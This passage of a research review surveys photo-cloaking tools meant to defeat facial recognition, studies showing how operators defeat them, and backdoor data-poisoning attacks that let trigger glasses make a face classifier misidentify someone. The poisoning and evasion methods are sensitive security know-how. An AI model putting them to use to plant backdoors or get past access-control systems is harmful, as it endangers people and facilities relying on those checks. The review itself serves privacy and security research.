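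When the user and the operator had the same extractor, cloaks protected the user in 100 percent of cases. With different extractors, ordinary cloaks moved the embedding much less. The team therefore hardened the user's extractor by adversarial training, that is, by training it further on perturbed images so that small changes affect its output less. Cloaks that work against a hardened network tend to work against others too, and cloaks made this way protected the user in 95 to 100 percent of cases. The rate was also 100 percent when the operator trained a whole network from scratch on WebFace with the cloaked pictures included. Protection depended on the number of people on the list, rising from 68 percent with two people to over 99 percent with more than six.

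To test commercial services, the team collected 82 photographs of one co-author. They uploaded 50 as pictures of a known person and submitted the other 32, uncloaked, as probes. When the uploaded pictures had cloaks made with a hardened extractor, Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++ all failed to recognize the co-author in any of the 32 probes, a 100 percent protection rate, but for only one face. Ordinary cloaks also gave full protection against Microsoft's service, but only 34 percent against Amazon's and none against Face++. Amazon's result matters most for face search because, according to Shan and colleagues, its service compares similarity scores and does not train on the uploaded pictures. They had not designed Fawkes for such a system, though they expected it to work.

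Protection fell below 39 percent once uncloaked pictures made up more than 15 percent of the user's pictures in the operator's training data. As a remedy, Shan and colleagues propose a second account, which they call a Sybil. The user fills it with pictures of another face, possibly a computer-generated one, and perturbs them so that their embeddings resemble those of her own clean photographs. The operator's model then associates two names with the same region of the embedding space and often outputs the wrong one. They report over 80 percent protection with a Sybil even when half of the user's training pictures were uncloaked.

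That figure is for a user who knows which extractor the operator has. When the Sybil pictures had to work against any of four extractors, average protection stayed above 65 percent as long as fewer than 31 percent of her pictures were uncloaked. A Sybil is also less useful against a ranked search than against a classifier that gives one name. In the two-dimensional example, a Sybil picture at 12° would score 0.999 and the friend's picture at 15° would score 0.996, so a detective would find both at the top of the list.

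Blurring the cloaked pictures or adding noise did not restore recognition, and heavy compression harmed the recognition of other people more than it weakened the cloak. Protection fell to 64 percent when the operator used a much more strongly hardened extractor. The user could restore it to 100 percent by raising the perturbation budget above 0.01, but this made the cloak more visible.

Shan and colleagues concede that cloaking cannot stop an operator who targets a particular person, that it will be less effective against agencies with lawful access to photographs, and that Fawkes is not future-proof. Ben Zhao, a member of the team, told the University of Chicago's computer science department that he expected countermeasures in the short term but thought such tools would still play a significant role in the long run.

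### LowKey and the ranked gallery

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, also alter photographs before they are posted, but they target the gallery, the set of identified images that a system searches for a match. They object that Fawkes assumes the operator trains a model on each person's pictures, while strong systems use an already trained feature extractor and look for the nearest embeddings. They add that Fawkes's commercial test used a gallery of only 50 images and counted only the top match, whereas police often work through a list of suspects.

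LowKey has no target person. It pushes the altered photograph x′ away from the original x in several extractors at once. In simplified form, the program solves

maximize over x′: (1/2n) Σ_i [ ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(x′))‖² + ‖f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′).

Here f_1 to f_n are the surrogate extractors. A detects and aligns the face, producing a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, and G blurs the picture slightly. LPIPS estimates how different the two photographs look, using a network trained on ordinary images, and α sets the weight of that penalty. Because LowKey has no fixed limit on how much it changes a photograph, some photographs come out looking much worse than others.

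LowKey sums over several surrogate extractors so that the attack transfers better to other extractors. Cherepanova and colleagues trained eight extractors on MS-Celeb-1M, so LowKey, like Fawkes, relies on models trained on scraped faces. When they computed the attack on one extractor and tested it on another, the right person was still among the 50 closest matches in up to 53 percent of searches. With an ensemble of four, the figure was between 0.6 and 5.5 percent on all eight. Half of those eight were in the ensemble and all were trained on the same pictures, so the result is weaker evidence of how the attack would perform against a company's private model.

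The blurred term protects against an operator who smooths images before embedding them. When LowKey used the term, such an operator's extractors ranked the right person first in at most 1 percent of searches, compared with 13 to 23 percent without it. The blur also leads LowKey to make broad, soft changes, which the team found slightly more pleasant to look at.

Cherepanova and colleagues then tested both tools on commercial services with FaceScrub, a collection of pictures of 530 public figures. They altered all the gallery pictures of 100 people and searched with unaltered ones. They added a million pictures of other people as distractors in the Amazon test. Microsoft's service trained on the uploaded gallery, so they used only the 530 public figures in that test. A smaller test used full-size photographs of ten people, with about 17 gallery pictures and 20 search pictures each. The table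 shows the share of searches that found the right person.

| Gallery pictures of the protected people | Amazon, first place | Amazon, top 50 | Microsoft, first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Full-size, unaltered | 89.0% | 98.5% | 86.0% |
| Full-size, LowKey at its strongest | 11.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% |

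Cherepanova and colleagues found that Fawkes barely changed how often the right person appeared in Amazon's top 50 matches, whereas Shan and colleagues had measured 100 percent protection against the same service. The difference may be partly due to how each team measured protection. Shan and colleagues counted a failure to match as a success, and Amazon declares a match only above a threshold. Cherepanova and colleagues looked at which pictures came closest, and a cloak can push a score below the threshold while leaving the right person at the top of the list. The teams also used different faces and galleries, and each was testing its own tool.

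LowKey's results are much better evidence about face search than those for Fawkes, because LowKey was tested on many people, with a large gallery and ranked results. It was much less effective on full-size photographs. Even with the strongest alteration, Amazon still placed the right person among its first 50 candidates in about a third of searches. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the way such services detect, align and shrink large images. The share fell to 11 percent when each person had only five pictures in the gallery, and to 19 percent when the probe images were as small as those from a poor security camera. The researchers therefore advise people to post smaller images and change their profile pictures less often. Saving the smaller test images as JPEG files raised Amazon's top-50 rate only slightly, from 2.4 to 3.8 percent.

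Both tools leave visible marks. Cherepanova and colleagues report that Fawkes can add what looks like a moustache or a line on the nose, and that LowKey changes the texture of the skin and adds spots. A version of LowKey that alters photographs less let Amazon's system find 17.2 percent of people among its top 50 matches, about seven times as many as with the full version. The team suspects that nobody can fool the best systems without visible changes. They also warn that LowKey does not always work and that a system hardened against it might get around it. A test published later in 2021 defeated both tools.

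### Pictures a classifier cannot learn from

Fawkes and LowKey give the operator a false version of a face. *Unlearnable* pictures are meant to give a model nothing useful at all. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, start from the way a classifier learns. In training, a program adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss L on each picture x_i with its label y_i. A picture whose loss is already close to zero causes hardly any adjustment. They therefore look for noise δ_i that makes the loss small:

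minimize over θ and δ: Σ_i L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i),

where f_θ is now a classifier and no colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 levels. The program alternates between training the network for a few steps and improving the noise.

In their face experiment, 50 of the 10,575 people in WebFace had protected all their training pictures. The resulting classifier correctly identified these 50 in 16 percent of clean test pictures, compared with 86 percent for everyone else. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, reduced the 16 percent to 8 with nearly the opposite method. They took a network already trained on faces and computed noise that made it mistake each protected person for one specific other person. The pictures kept their correct labels, so a new classifier trained on them learned to connect each protected person's name with someone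 else's features.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that noise that lowers the loss and noise that causes errors both consist of very simple patterns, which would explain why they have the same effect. A linear model, a simple classifier, could assign over 90 percent of the noise to the correct label without the pictures. A network trained on the altered pictures relies on these patterns and neglects the object shown, so it performs poorly on clean photographs, which lack them. To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues added simple random patterns, one family per person, which a computer can generate in seconds. Accuracy on 50 protected people in WebFace fell to 13.6 percent.

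These low figures depend on the operator training on the pictures in nearly the form their owners posted them. In *Unlearnable Faces*, Oh, Park and Lee (2026) pasted small faces into larger scenes, then cropped and resized them as a recognition system would, and trained a classifier on 25 people. The classifier reached 72.8 percent accuracy without protection and 70.1 percent with Huang and colleagues' noise spread over the whole scene. Confining the noise to the face reduced accuracy to 37 percent. Yu and colleagues' patterns gave no real protection in this test, but they also failed on uncropped faces, so cropping cannot explain the failure.

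Oh and colleagues included the cropping and resizing when they calculated their own noise, which produced coarse patterns that survive shrinking. Accuracy then fell to between 4.9 and 6.9 percent, close to the 4 percent expected from guessing, but rose to 20.8 percent when a simulated website compressed the pictures before the operator collected them.

### Why these tests say little about a search engine

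Unlearnable noise disrupts the connection a classifier has to learn between a name and the pictures labeled with it. A search engine for scraped photographs only compares embeddings. The woman's name may be on the page that a search result links to, but the network never learns it, so it has no label to connect with the noise. The noise would protect her only if it also moved the gallery embedding away from that of her clean face, which it is not optimized to do.

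Huang and colleagues observed this themselves when they took the network that had correctly identified the 50 protected people only 16 percent of the time and used its embeddings to decide whether two clean pictures showed the same person. It did this well for the protected people, though somewhat less well than for the others. Its extractor had learned to compare faces by training on the 10,525 unprotected people. Huang and colleagues point out that about 2,600 people are enough to train a good extractor, and conclude that stopping an extractor from learning is much harder than stopping a classifier.

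They managed this only by making every picture in WebFace unlearnable. The area under the curve, which is the probability that two pictures of the same person score higher than two pictures of different people, then fell from 0.9975 to 0.53, close to chance. No individual can alter every picture in a training set, and in one as large as Clearview's, a few thousand clean identities could be enough to train a working model.

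Many of the Fawkes results have a similar weakness, since they come from a final layer trained on the user's own pictures. A cloak still changes the feature vector that a face search engine compares, but whether it changes it enough to prevent a match depends on the operator's feature extractor.

### The Fawkes software now

Fawkes is still available as a free download for Windows, Mac and Linux, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*, which appeared several years after the program's first release in August 2020. The *Fawkes* entry in Safety's database of software packages lists 1.0.4 as the latest version. Its notes on version 0.3 mention a new way of choosing the target person that made visible marks much less likely.

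Development appears to have stopped. As of March 2025, the developers had not changed the code since 2 August 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. They had not formally closed the project, and 42 reported issues remained open.

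## The 2021 test that broke Fawkes and LowKey, and the cloaks proposed since

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue that no cloak can protect people permanently, because the operator acts after the photos are cloaked. They tested this argument on Fawkes and LowKey, with one operator who prepares for cloaks and another who waits for better models.

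### A game in rounds

Earlier work on cloaks modeled a single round, in which a user alters her pictures and posts them, an operator trains a model on them, and the user wins if the model misidentifies a new, unaltered picture of her. The alterations must also be too small to notice. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues object that this setup leaves out time, since people keep posting pictures and operators keep scraping them.

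Their version runs in rounds, numbered i = 1, 2, 3, ... In each round, the user posts new pictures with the cloak she thinks best at the time. The operator adds them to its store, picks a training method, train_i, and applies it to any of the pictures collected so far. The user can change her cloak between rounds, but not on pictures she has already posted. A cloak from round j therefore has to defeat train_j and every later method.

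The operator needs only one method that works on some of a user's old pictures. It can then ignore everything she posts later, because faces change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research in which a model trained on pictures of people at 20 still recognized them at 30. They conclude that there can be no arms race, since a better cloak protects only new pictures, which the operator doesn't need.

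The operator also has more information than the user. Both tools are public, so the operator can cloak pictures and study them, while the user usually never learns whether her cloak worked.

### An operator who trains on cloaked pictures

The experiments used FaceScrub, the same dataset of 530 celebrities as the LowKey tests. In each run, one celebrity played the user. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked 70 percent of that person's pictures at each tool's strongest setting, to represent online posts, and kept the other 30 percent unaltered as probes. They left the pictures of the remaining 529 people uncloaked. The system gave each probe the name attached to the nearest embedding, as a gallery search would. The researchers repeated this with 20 users and averaged the error rates.

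The 2021 test began with the WebFace-trained extractor that the first version of Fawkes uses as its surrogate. The cloaks worked against this extractor, and the system gave the wrong name for 55 to 77 percent of the cloaking users' probes, depending on the tool, compared with 8 percent for people without cloaks.

The researchers then ran the tools on pictures of up to 265 other FaceScrub celebrities. They trained the extractor for another 500 steps of 32 pictures each, very little training by the field's standards, so that it would give cloaked and clean pictures of the same person similar embeddings. The error rate for cloaking users fell to that of everybody else, which the 2023 commentary *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* (ICLR Blogposts) puts at 5 to 8 percent. The extractor also resisted the cloaks on PubFig, a second celebrity collection not used in its training.

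Hardening a model is normally difficult because the attacker can compute a new perturbation against the hardened version. An operator doesn't have this problem with photographs that are already posted, because their perturbations are fixed. It may even harden its model by accident if the training set contains both cloaked and clean pictures of the same people under the same names.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also repeated the test with a classifier whose final layer trains on the users' pictures, the design used in most of the original Fawkes experiments. Without special preparation against cloaking, its error rate was at least 93 percent, compared with 73 to 77 percent for nearest-neighbour matching with the same cloaks. Some of Fawkes's early success therefore came from testing it on a design that is easier to poison. Training on cloaked samples restored ordinary accuracy in both designs.

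An operator that doesn't want to lose a little accuracy on ordinary pictures by switching to a robust extractor can run two extractors together. MagFace, one of the most accurate extractors in the study, ranked the right person first for 96.6 percent of clean probes and in the top two for only slightly more, 96.8 percent. Taking the second candidate from a robust extractor instead worked much better, because the two extractors make different mistakes.

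The operator can also automate the choice by consulting the robust extractor only when MagFace finds no close match. Fewer than 2 percent of clean pictures trigger this step. Cloaked gallery pictures usually trigger it, because they lie far from the user's real face and often far from everybody else's too. Two users could get around the check by working together. If Anna cloaks her pictures to resemble Beth's face, a photograph of Beth will closely match a picture labelled Anna. The operator can counter this by testing whether the matching gallery picture is cloaked and, if it is, consulting the robust extractor.

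### Detecting a cloak

For that check, the researchers trained a small image classifier on clean and cloaked pictures of 25 people and tested it on pictures of 20 others. For both LowKey and the strongest Fawkes setting, the classifier's precision (the share of flagged pictures that really had a cloak) and recall (the share of cloaked pictures that it flagged) were 99.8 percent. Fawkes's weakest setting reduced recall only to 98.4 percent.

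A detector trained only on Fawkes pictures found nearly all the LowKey pictures, but one trained only on LowKey pictures missed more than half of the Fawkes ones. An operator may therefore need a copy of a tool to detect its output reliably, and a copy is easy to get when the tool is public.

These tests used equal numbers of clean and cloaked pictures, whereas almost every picture on the web is clean. If one in 10,000 were cloaked, a detector that wrongly flags 0.2 percent of clean pictures would flag about 20 clean pictures for each cloaked one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that a false alarm does little harm, because the operator only discards a usable picture. But they also warn that police might single out people who cloak their photographs, and the same detector would then mostly flag people who had never used a cloaking tool.

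### An operator who waits

The second operator doesn't know that cloaks exist. It replaces its extractor when a better one appears and recomputes the embeddings of its old pictures. To simulate this, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the tools on several extractors that had not been trained on cloaked pictures.

The first release of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, its own surrogate. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, was much stronger. According to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), the developers had moved to ArcFace models and made the program select among models at random. The error rate reached 100 percent on the model it targeted, and the cloaks also worked on several older extractors. They failed on MagFace, although it is the same general type of network as the targeted model and was trained on the same collection of celebrities. As the paper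 describes them, the two differ mainly in the formula that each minimizes in training. An operator might change that formula for unrelated reasons, and the change was enough to undo the protection.

LowKey did better and defeated MagFace, but it failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general model for matching images with text, that the researchers had adapted to faces. CLIP as released failed to put the right person first for 17 percent of clean probes and 29 percent of those from LowKey users. Training CLIP on faces cut its error rate below 5 percent but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. The researchers then blended the weights of the two versions, 60 percent from the trained one and 40 percent from the original. The blend was wrong for 8 percent of clean probes and 16 percent of those from LowKey users. LowKey still doubled the error rate, but it gave users little protection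 because the system recognized them about five times out of six.

Updating Fawkes did not protect people who had already used its first release. When a person had cloaked half of their pictures with that release and half with version 1.0, the extractor that version 1.0 defeats completely had an error rate of only 6 percent. The old cloaks had almost no effect on that extractor, so it could match new photographs to the pictures that carried them.

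The release dates weaken the paper's evidence that waiting for newer models defeats cloaks. MagFace appeared eight months after the first release of Fawkes but a month before version 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. For Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey, the tests mostly show that cloaks fail on sufficiently different models, whether or not those models are newer.

In a separate experiment, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs of objects and animals, because researchers have published so many models for it. They computed perturbations against four models available in 2015 and tried the altered pictures on later ones. The table gives the share of pictures that some of these models labelled correctly.

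| Model | Published | Unaltered pictures | Pictures altered to fool 2015 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ResNeSt-101 | April 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The perturbations clearly weaken over five years, but not steadily. The 2019 model in the table did much worse than the one from 2018, and even the best model lost 26 percentage points. An operator who picked a new model at random might have had to wait a long time. An operator who knew about cloaks could test each candidate on cloaked pictures of celebrities and keep the best, so in practice the two strategies work well together.

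### One unaltered picture

In all these tests, the user had cloaked every picture available to the operator, which few people could manage. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked picture was enough to break the protection.

The reason is that a nearest-neighbour search depends only on a person's best-matching picture. If her gallery pictures are g_1 to g_n and the probe is p, her score is

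S(p) = max_i s(p, g_i),

and adding more cloaked pictures can never lower a maximum. In the earlier example with angles, the friend's clean photograph scores 0.996 whether the gallery holds five cloaked pictures of the woman or five hundred. A classifier that learns from all of her pictures together is more forgiving, which is why Shan and colleagues could still measure some protection when a small share of the pictures had no cloak.

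Suppose each picture of her has a 2 percent chance of being posted uncloaked, because she forgets or somebody else posts it. With 100 pictures, the chance that none is posted uncloaked is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent.

The survey by Wenger and colleagues describes FoggySight, a scheme in which volunteers alter their own pictures to fill the top of the ranking when someone they want to protect is searched for. This could help even if a clean picture of that person is still online, because it might drop out of the list that a detective reads. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues answer that the operator can search only pictures posted before the first tools of this kind came out. They write that even a perfect cloak would come too late for anyone who already had photographs online by then.

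### What the argument assumes

The game assumes that the operator can assign every scraped picture to the right person. A search engine needs less, because it can return the matching picture with a link to the page where the user can read the name. The robust extractor also needed names only for the celebrities in its extra training, not for the people it later had to recognize. The assumption matters more when somebody posts under a pseudonym, because the search may find her account without revealing who she is, unless it also finds a matching picture with her name on it.

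Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concede that using tidy datasets and having only one user cloak their photos may have made the operator's task easier. Other choices favoured the user. They counted only the first match, not a longer list of candidates. They also used face crops of fixed size, so they did not test whether the cloaks would survive a company's own cropping and shrinking.

If every user's cloak depended on a secret random element, an operator who trained on one person's cloaks might not get any help against another's. They call the design of such a cloak an open problem. The random choice of models in Fawkes 1.0 was not enough, because both the robust extractor and the detector still worked against it. Secret randomness would also offer no protection from an operator who waits for better recognition models.

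Version 1.0 came out before the paper, so it was not a reply to it. In the Fawkes team's survey, Wenger and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They state that no existing tool, including their own, gives strong protection against systems that keep evolving, and that an operator who keeps adapting "may always (or eventually)" win. They still consider cloaked galleries promising because a growing number of protected pictures could slowly disguise a person's true features. This could happen if the operator averages all of a person's pictures into one embedding, but not if the search compares the probe with each picture separately.

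Radiya-Dixit and colleagues see legislation as the only remedy, and they worry that cloaks do harm in the meantime, because people who would never have posted their photographs may do so if they trust the tool. According to a commentary in ICLR Blogposts, the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept so final a conclusion. The commentary supports legislation, but also a technical stopgap while lawmakers work on it. Such a stopgap would mainly help people with no uncloaked pictures online, and only until the operator changed its extractor.

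### Cloaks on the probe

Some later tools cloak the probe, the photograph submitted for identification. *Ulixes* (2020) discusses the 2021 result and gives it as a reason to stop relying on poisoning. If a stalker copies a picture from the woman's anonymous dating profile and submits it to a face search engine that already holds clean photographs of her, a working cloak prevents the search from connecting the profile with her name. The cloak does not protect her from the shop's camera, which records her face without it.

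FaceCloak, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, belongs to this group. Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, wanted to spare users the slow computation of a new cloak for every photograph. Their program takes one picture of the user and generates eight synthetic ones with other expressions, poses and lighting. It then computes a single mask δ that works on all eight, which the user can add to any later photograph almost instantly. If S_1 to S_n are the synthetic pictures and f is the surrogate extractor, the program minimizes, in simplified form,

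(1/n) Σ_i [ ‖f(S_i + δ) − f(G_far)‖ − ‖f(S_i + δ) − f(G_near)‖ ],

where G_far and G_near are the pictures in a gallery whose embeddings lie furthest from the user's and closest to it. The mask pulls her embedding towards the first and pushes it away from the second.

For the main test, Yahn and colleagues took 500 people with 20 pictures each. They used a masked picture of one person to search a gallery of that person's other pictures, unmasked, and 10,000 pictures of strangers. With ArcFace as the surrogate, the nearest gallery picture showed somebody else in 85.4 percent of searches, averaged over six recognition models. In 79.3 percent, none of the five nearest pictures showed the right person. ArcFace was one of the six models, but without it the 85.4 percent average falls only to 84.5 percent. On a second set of 500 celebrities, the average was 80.9 percent.

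Clean pictures in the gallery do not ruin this kind of protection as they ruin Fawkes's, which is an advantage. But the result is little evidence of how well a gallery of cloaked pictures protects someone, even though the similarity between two embeddings is the same in either direction. In the angle example, the woman's clean pictures are at about 15°, her cloaked ones at 120° and the target at 170°. If a cloaked picture is the probe, it scores −0.259 against her clean photograph and 0.643 against the target, so the target ranks first and she is not identified. If the probe is a clean picture at 10° and the gallery holds only her cloaked pictures and the target, she scores −0.342 and the target −0.940, so she ranks first and is identified. Her cloak fails in the gallery because it does not move the probe closer to any stranger, as cloaking the probe itself can.

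FaceCloak's results may also depend on access to the gallery. The paper describes the distant picture as part of the gallery set and uses the same term for the collection it searches. If the two are the same, the stranger whom the mask imitates is always there to be returned as the top match. A real user cannot choose her target from Clearview's files, so she could not rely on this advantage.

The comparison with rival tools should be similarly discounted. Yahn and colleagues allow most pixels to change by up to 8 of 255 colour levels, to match earlier studies, but they allow 32 around the eyes, nose and mouth and in finely textured areas. Without these larger changes and a third refinement, protection averaged 76.6 percent across the three surrogates in the main test, below the roughly 79 percent of AdvCloak, the strongest rival. The ablation on the celebrity set gives 81 percent without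 the refinements and 87.5 percent with them, which doesn't match the main results for that set.

In another experiment, FaceCloak computed a new mask for each picture to make it pass as a specific other person. The masks worked in 82.9 percent of cases on average. FaceNet was the hardest of the four models to fool, although forehead patches and face paint had fooled it easily. The masks worked against it in 65.5 percent of cases.

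Yahn and colleagues tried blur, noise, JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast, and report that the masks largely kept their effect. They did not test the masks against a commercial service, a program that removes the mask, or an extractor trained on FaceCloak pictures. The stalker can also keep the photograph and search again when a better extractor comes out. Using one mask for all of a person's pictures is another weakness, because anybody who has the same photograph with and without the mask can, in principle, subtract one from the other and then remove the mask from the rest. Shan and colleagues gave every photograph a different cloak partly to prevent this.

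*AEGIS* (Wolkiewicz, Pechko and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to three-dimensional avatars, lifelike digital heads that a program can turn and animate. A thief with a copy of such an avatar might use it to pass an online identity check that asks the person to turn their head. AEGIS changes the colours stored in the avatar itself in ways that work from many viewpoints. A cloak on one flat image wouldn't help, because the thief can render the avatar from a new angle.

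The researchers used protected images of 60 avatars to search a gallery that held a clean embedding of each subject, along with 10,177 other identities. They computed the protection on three open recognition models and tested it on a fourth, repeating this so that each of the four was the test model once. Recognition fell to nearly zero. As with FaceCloak, this result applies to a protected probe and an unprotected gallery.

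Tests on commercial services are still rare in this field. *Ulixes* mentions an older tool, Face-Off, which cut the accuracy of three commercial services by about half but was slow and left very noticeable noise in the pictures.

### Removing a cloak

An operator can also keep its extractor and try to remove the cloak from the picture. Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step, are well suited to this because they can treat a cloak as noise. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) addresses the problem this creates for people who make cloaks with diffusion models, which tend to remove the perturbation as they generate the picture. Its method adjusts the model's internal representation of the image to weaken this effect.

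*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection is left after someone tries to restore the original picture from a cloaked one. DiffPure cleans pictures with a diffusion model. CycleGAN learns to turn cloaked pictures into clean ones from unpaired examples, while BINN learns from cloaked and uncloaked versions of the same picture. The table gives the share of restored pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild that a recognition system still failed to identify.

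| Cloak | After DiffPure | After CycleGAN | After BINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | 23.1% | 18.4% | 10.1% |
| Chameleon | 70.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| ARFP, the paper's own cloak | 93.4% | 86.5% | 91.2% |

These figures include ordinary recognition errors. The eight models in the study misidentified 3 to 17 percent of uncloaked faces, about 9 percent on average, so a Fawkes user whose pictures had gone through BINN was hardly better off than someone who had done nothing. The comparison doesn't include a score for Fawkes before restoration, so Fawkes may have scored low partly because its cloak was weak from the start.

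Chameleon's result is directly relevant to FaceCloak, which comes from the same group at Georgia Tech and also gives each user a personal mask. FaceCloak outperforms Chameleon, a 2024 tool, in ordinary tests, but nobody has published a restoration test of FaceCloak.

A cloaked photograph can reveal a person's identity even without restoration. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack that rebuilds a face from only a leaked embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. When the original photographs had been cloaked with Fawkes at its medium setting, another recognition model still often accepted the rebuilt faces as the right person.

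ARFP, the cloak that Zhang and colleagues propose, depends on a secret key of 256 bits. A generator G turns the photograph x, the key k and a random number m into the protected picture z = G(x, k, m). A second network, R, restores the original for anybody who has the key, while a third, A, tries to restore it without the key. In simplified form, training solves

minimize over G and R, maximize over A: ‖x − R(z, k, m)‖ − λ · ‖x − A(z)‖.

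Training pushes A to reduce its own restoration error, and pushes G and R to make the keyed restoration accurate and A's poor. The constant λ sets the balance between these aims. Both the key and training against A were necessary. After BINN, the full design gave 91.2 percent protection, compared with 24.5 percent for a version trained without A and 41.2 percent for one without the key.

The key resembles the secret randomness that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues called an open problem, and ARFP is the most serious attempt described here to plan for an operator who responds. But its tests allow that operator few options. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operator has no access to the inner workings of the cloaking program. If the program became public, an operator could run it with thousands of keys of its own choosing. Instead of restoring the photograph, as A is trained to do, an operator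 could also train its extractor to give cloaked and clean pictures similar embeddings, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did. The paper does not test ARFP against that. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the attacks they evaluated and are not a security guarantee.

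## Backdoors planted through training images

People who cloak their photographs want a system to fail on their own face. Anyone who can add pictures to the training set can try to plant a backdoor, a learned rule that can make an ordinary object, such as a pair of glasses, act as a trigger on any face. Sharif and colleagues had to compute a pattern for their glasses that worked against an already trained network. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the glasses before training, and the network learns to react to them.

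### Ordinary glasses as a key

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) consider a company that uses facial recognition to unlock its doors. A member of the team that collects the training pictures adds a few labelled with the wrong name, to make the system mistake anybody wearing a certain pair of glasses for a colleague with access to most rooms. The attacker doesn't know the network or the rest of the training set.

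The researchers took about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people from YouTube and trained a network called DeepID to name them. Like the networks in the eyeglass experiments, it is a classifier. To make a poisoned picture, they pasted an image k of the glasses onto a random face x and labelled the result with the name of the target, the person they wanted to impersonate. Where the glasses cover the face, each pixel becomes

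x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x,

and the rest of the picture stays the same. At α = 1 the glasses are opaque, while at α = 0.2 they are a faint tint that a human checker could easily overlook.

With medium-sized opaque glasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned pictures, or about one in 10,000, were enough to plant the backdoor. When the researchers pasted the glasses onto other faces, the network identified around 90 percent of them as the target, with a probability above 0.85. Other glasses never set off the backdoor. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 97.5 and 98 percent, compared with 97.8 percent for a network trained without poisoned pictures, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

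Glasses that were faint in training and opaque in use also worked, but the number of poisoned pictures needed depended on the design. Purple sunglasses again passed a 90 percent success rate with only 57 pictures. Black-framed reading glasses cover much less of the face, and the large size succeeded only 7 percent of the time with 57 pictures. With 577 pictures, every design passed 90 percent. An attacker who needs only one photograph to be accepted can use far fewer. Chen and colleagues added five copies of a photograph to the training data, each with slight random noise and the target's name, and the network identified further noisy copies as the target in all ten trials.

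The researchers then tested real glasses on five friends, using black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses, and photographed each person from five angles. To test each friend, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four and up to 180 edited pictures. With 40 poisoned pictures, two of the five friends passed as the target in every photograph with the sunglasses, but the other three still failed in some photographs even with 200 poisoned pictures. The reading glasses were less reliable. With 80 poisoned pictures, the network misidentified every friend as the target in at least one of five photographs. The sample is too small to give a meaningful success rate, but it shows that shop-bought glasses can trigger a backdoor on a face that was not in the training set.

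Chen and colleagues tried three defences. Counting the pictures under each name did not help, because the counts already varied widely in the clean data. Discarding the 5 percent of pictures that differed most from the average picture removed none of the poisoned ones. Finally, they started from a network trained on clean faces and trained only its last layer on the poisoned set. The attack with faint purple sunglasses then needed 577 pictures to reach 85 percent and 1,154 to reach 95. The attack with five noisy copies worked as well as before, and the real glasses were no harder to use.

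Later defence research often starts from this attack. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), for example, reproduces the sunglasses backdoor on DeepID as one of its three test cases. A defence developed on such cases protects a classifier, which is a different task from protecting an extractor.

### Poisoned pictures with the right name

Someone looking through Chen and colleagues' training set might have noticed dozens of different faces under one name. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need mislabeled faces. The attacker slightly alters genuine pictures of the target, which keep the correct name and don't show the trigger. In the paper's example, an employee wants a classifier to identify him as the chief executive whenever he wears a special pair of sunglasses.

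As Fawkes does with a user's pictures, a program moves the embeddings of some of the executive's pictures towards those of the employee in sunglasses. In the version called feature matching, it looks for the perturbations δ_j that minimize

‖ (1/m) Σ_i f(x̃_i) − (1/n) Σ_j f(x_j + δ_j) ‖²,

where f is the extractor, x̃_1 to x̃_m are pictures of the employee wearing the sunglasses, and x_1 to x_n are the pictures of the executive that the attacker alters. A classifier trained on the result learns to connect this region of the embedding space with the executive's name. Another version, parameter matching, chooses perturbations that steer the network's training along the path it would take with wrongly labelled pictures.

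Dao and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without seven triggers and added pictures of 90 public figures. Their classifier started from a network pretrained on VGGFace2. They altered 30 pictures of the target for the sunglasses trigger and 26 for the fake beard trigger, less than 0.3 percent of the training set, and changed each colour value by at most 16 of 255 levels. The table shows how often the classifier mistook the employee wearing the trigger for the target.

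| Poisoned pictures | Sunglasses, only the last layer trained | Sunglasses, whole network trained | Fake beard, whole network trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee wearing the real trigger, wrong name | 99.3% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Employee with the trigger pasted in, wrong name | 72.7% | 17.3% | 59.5% |
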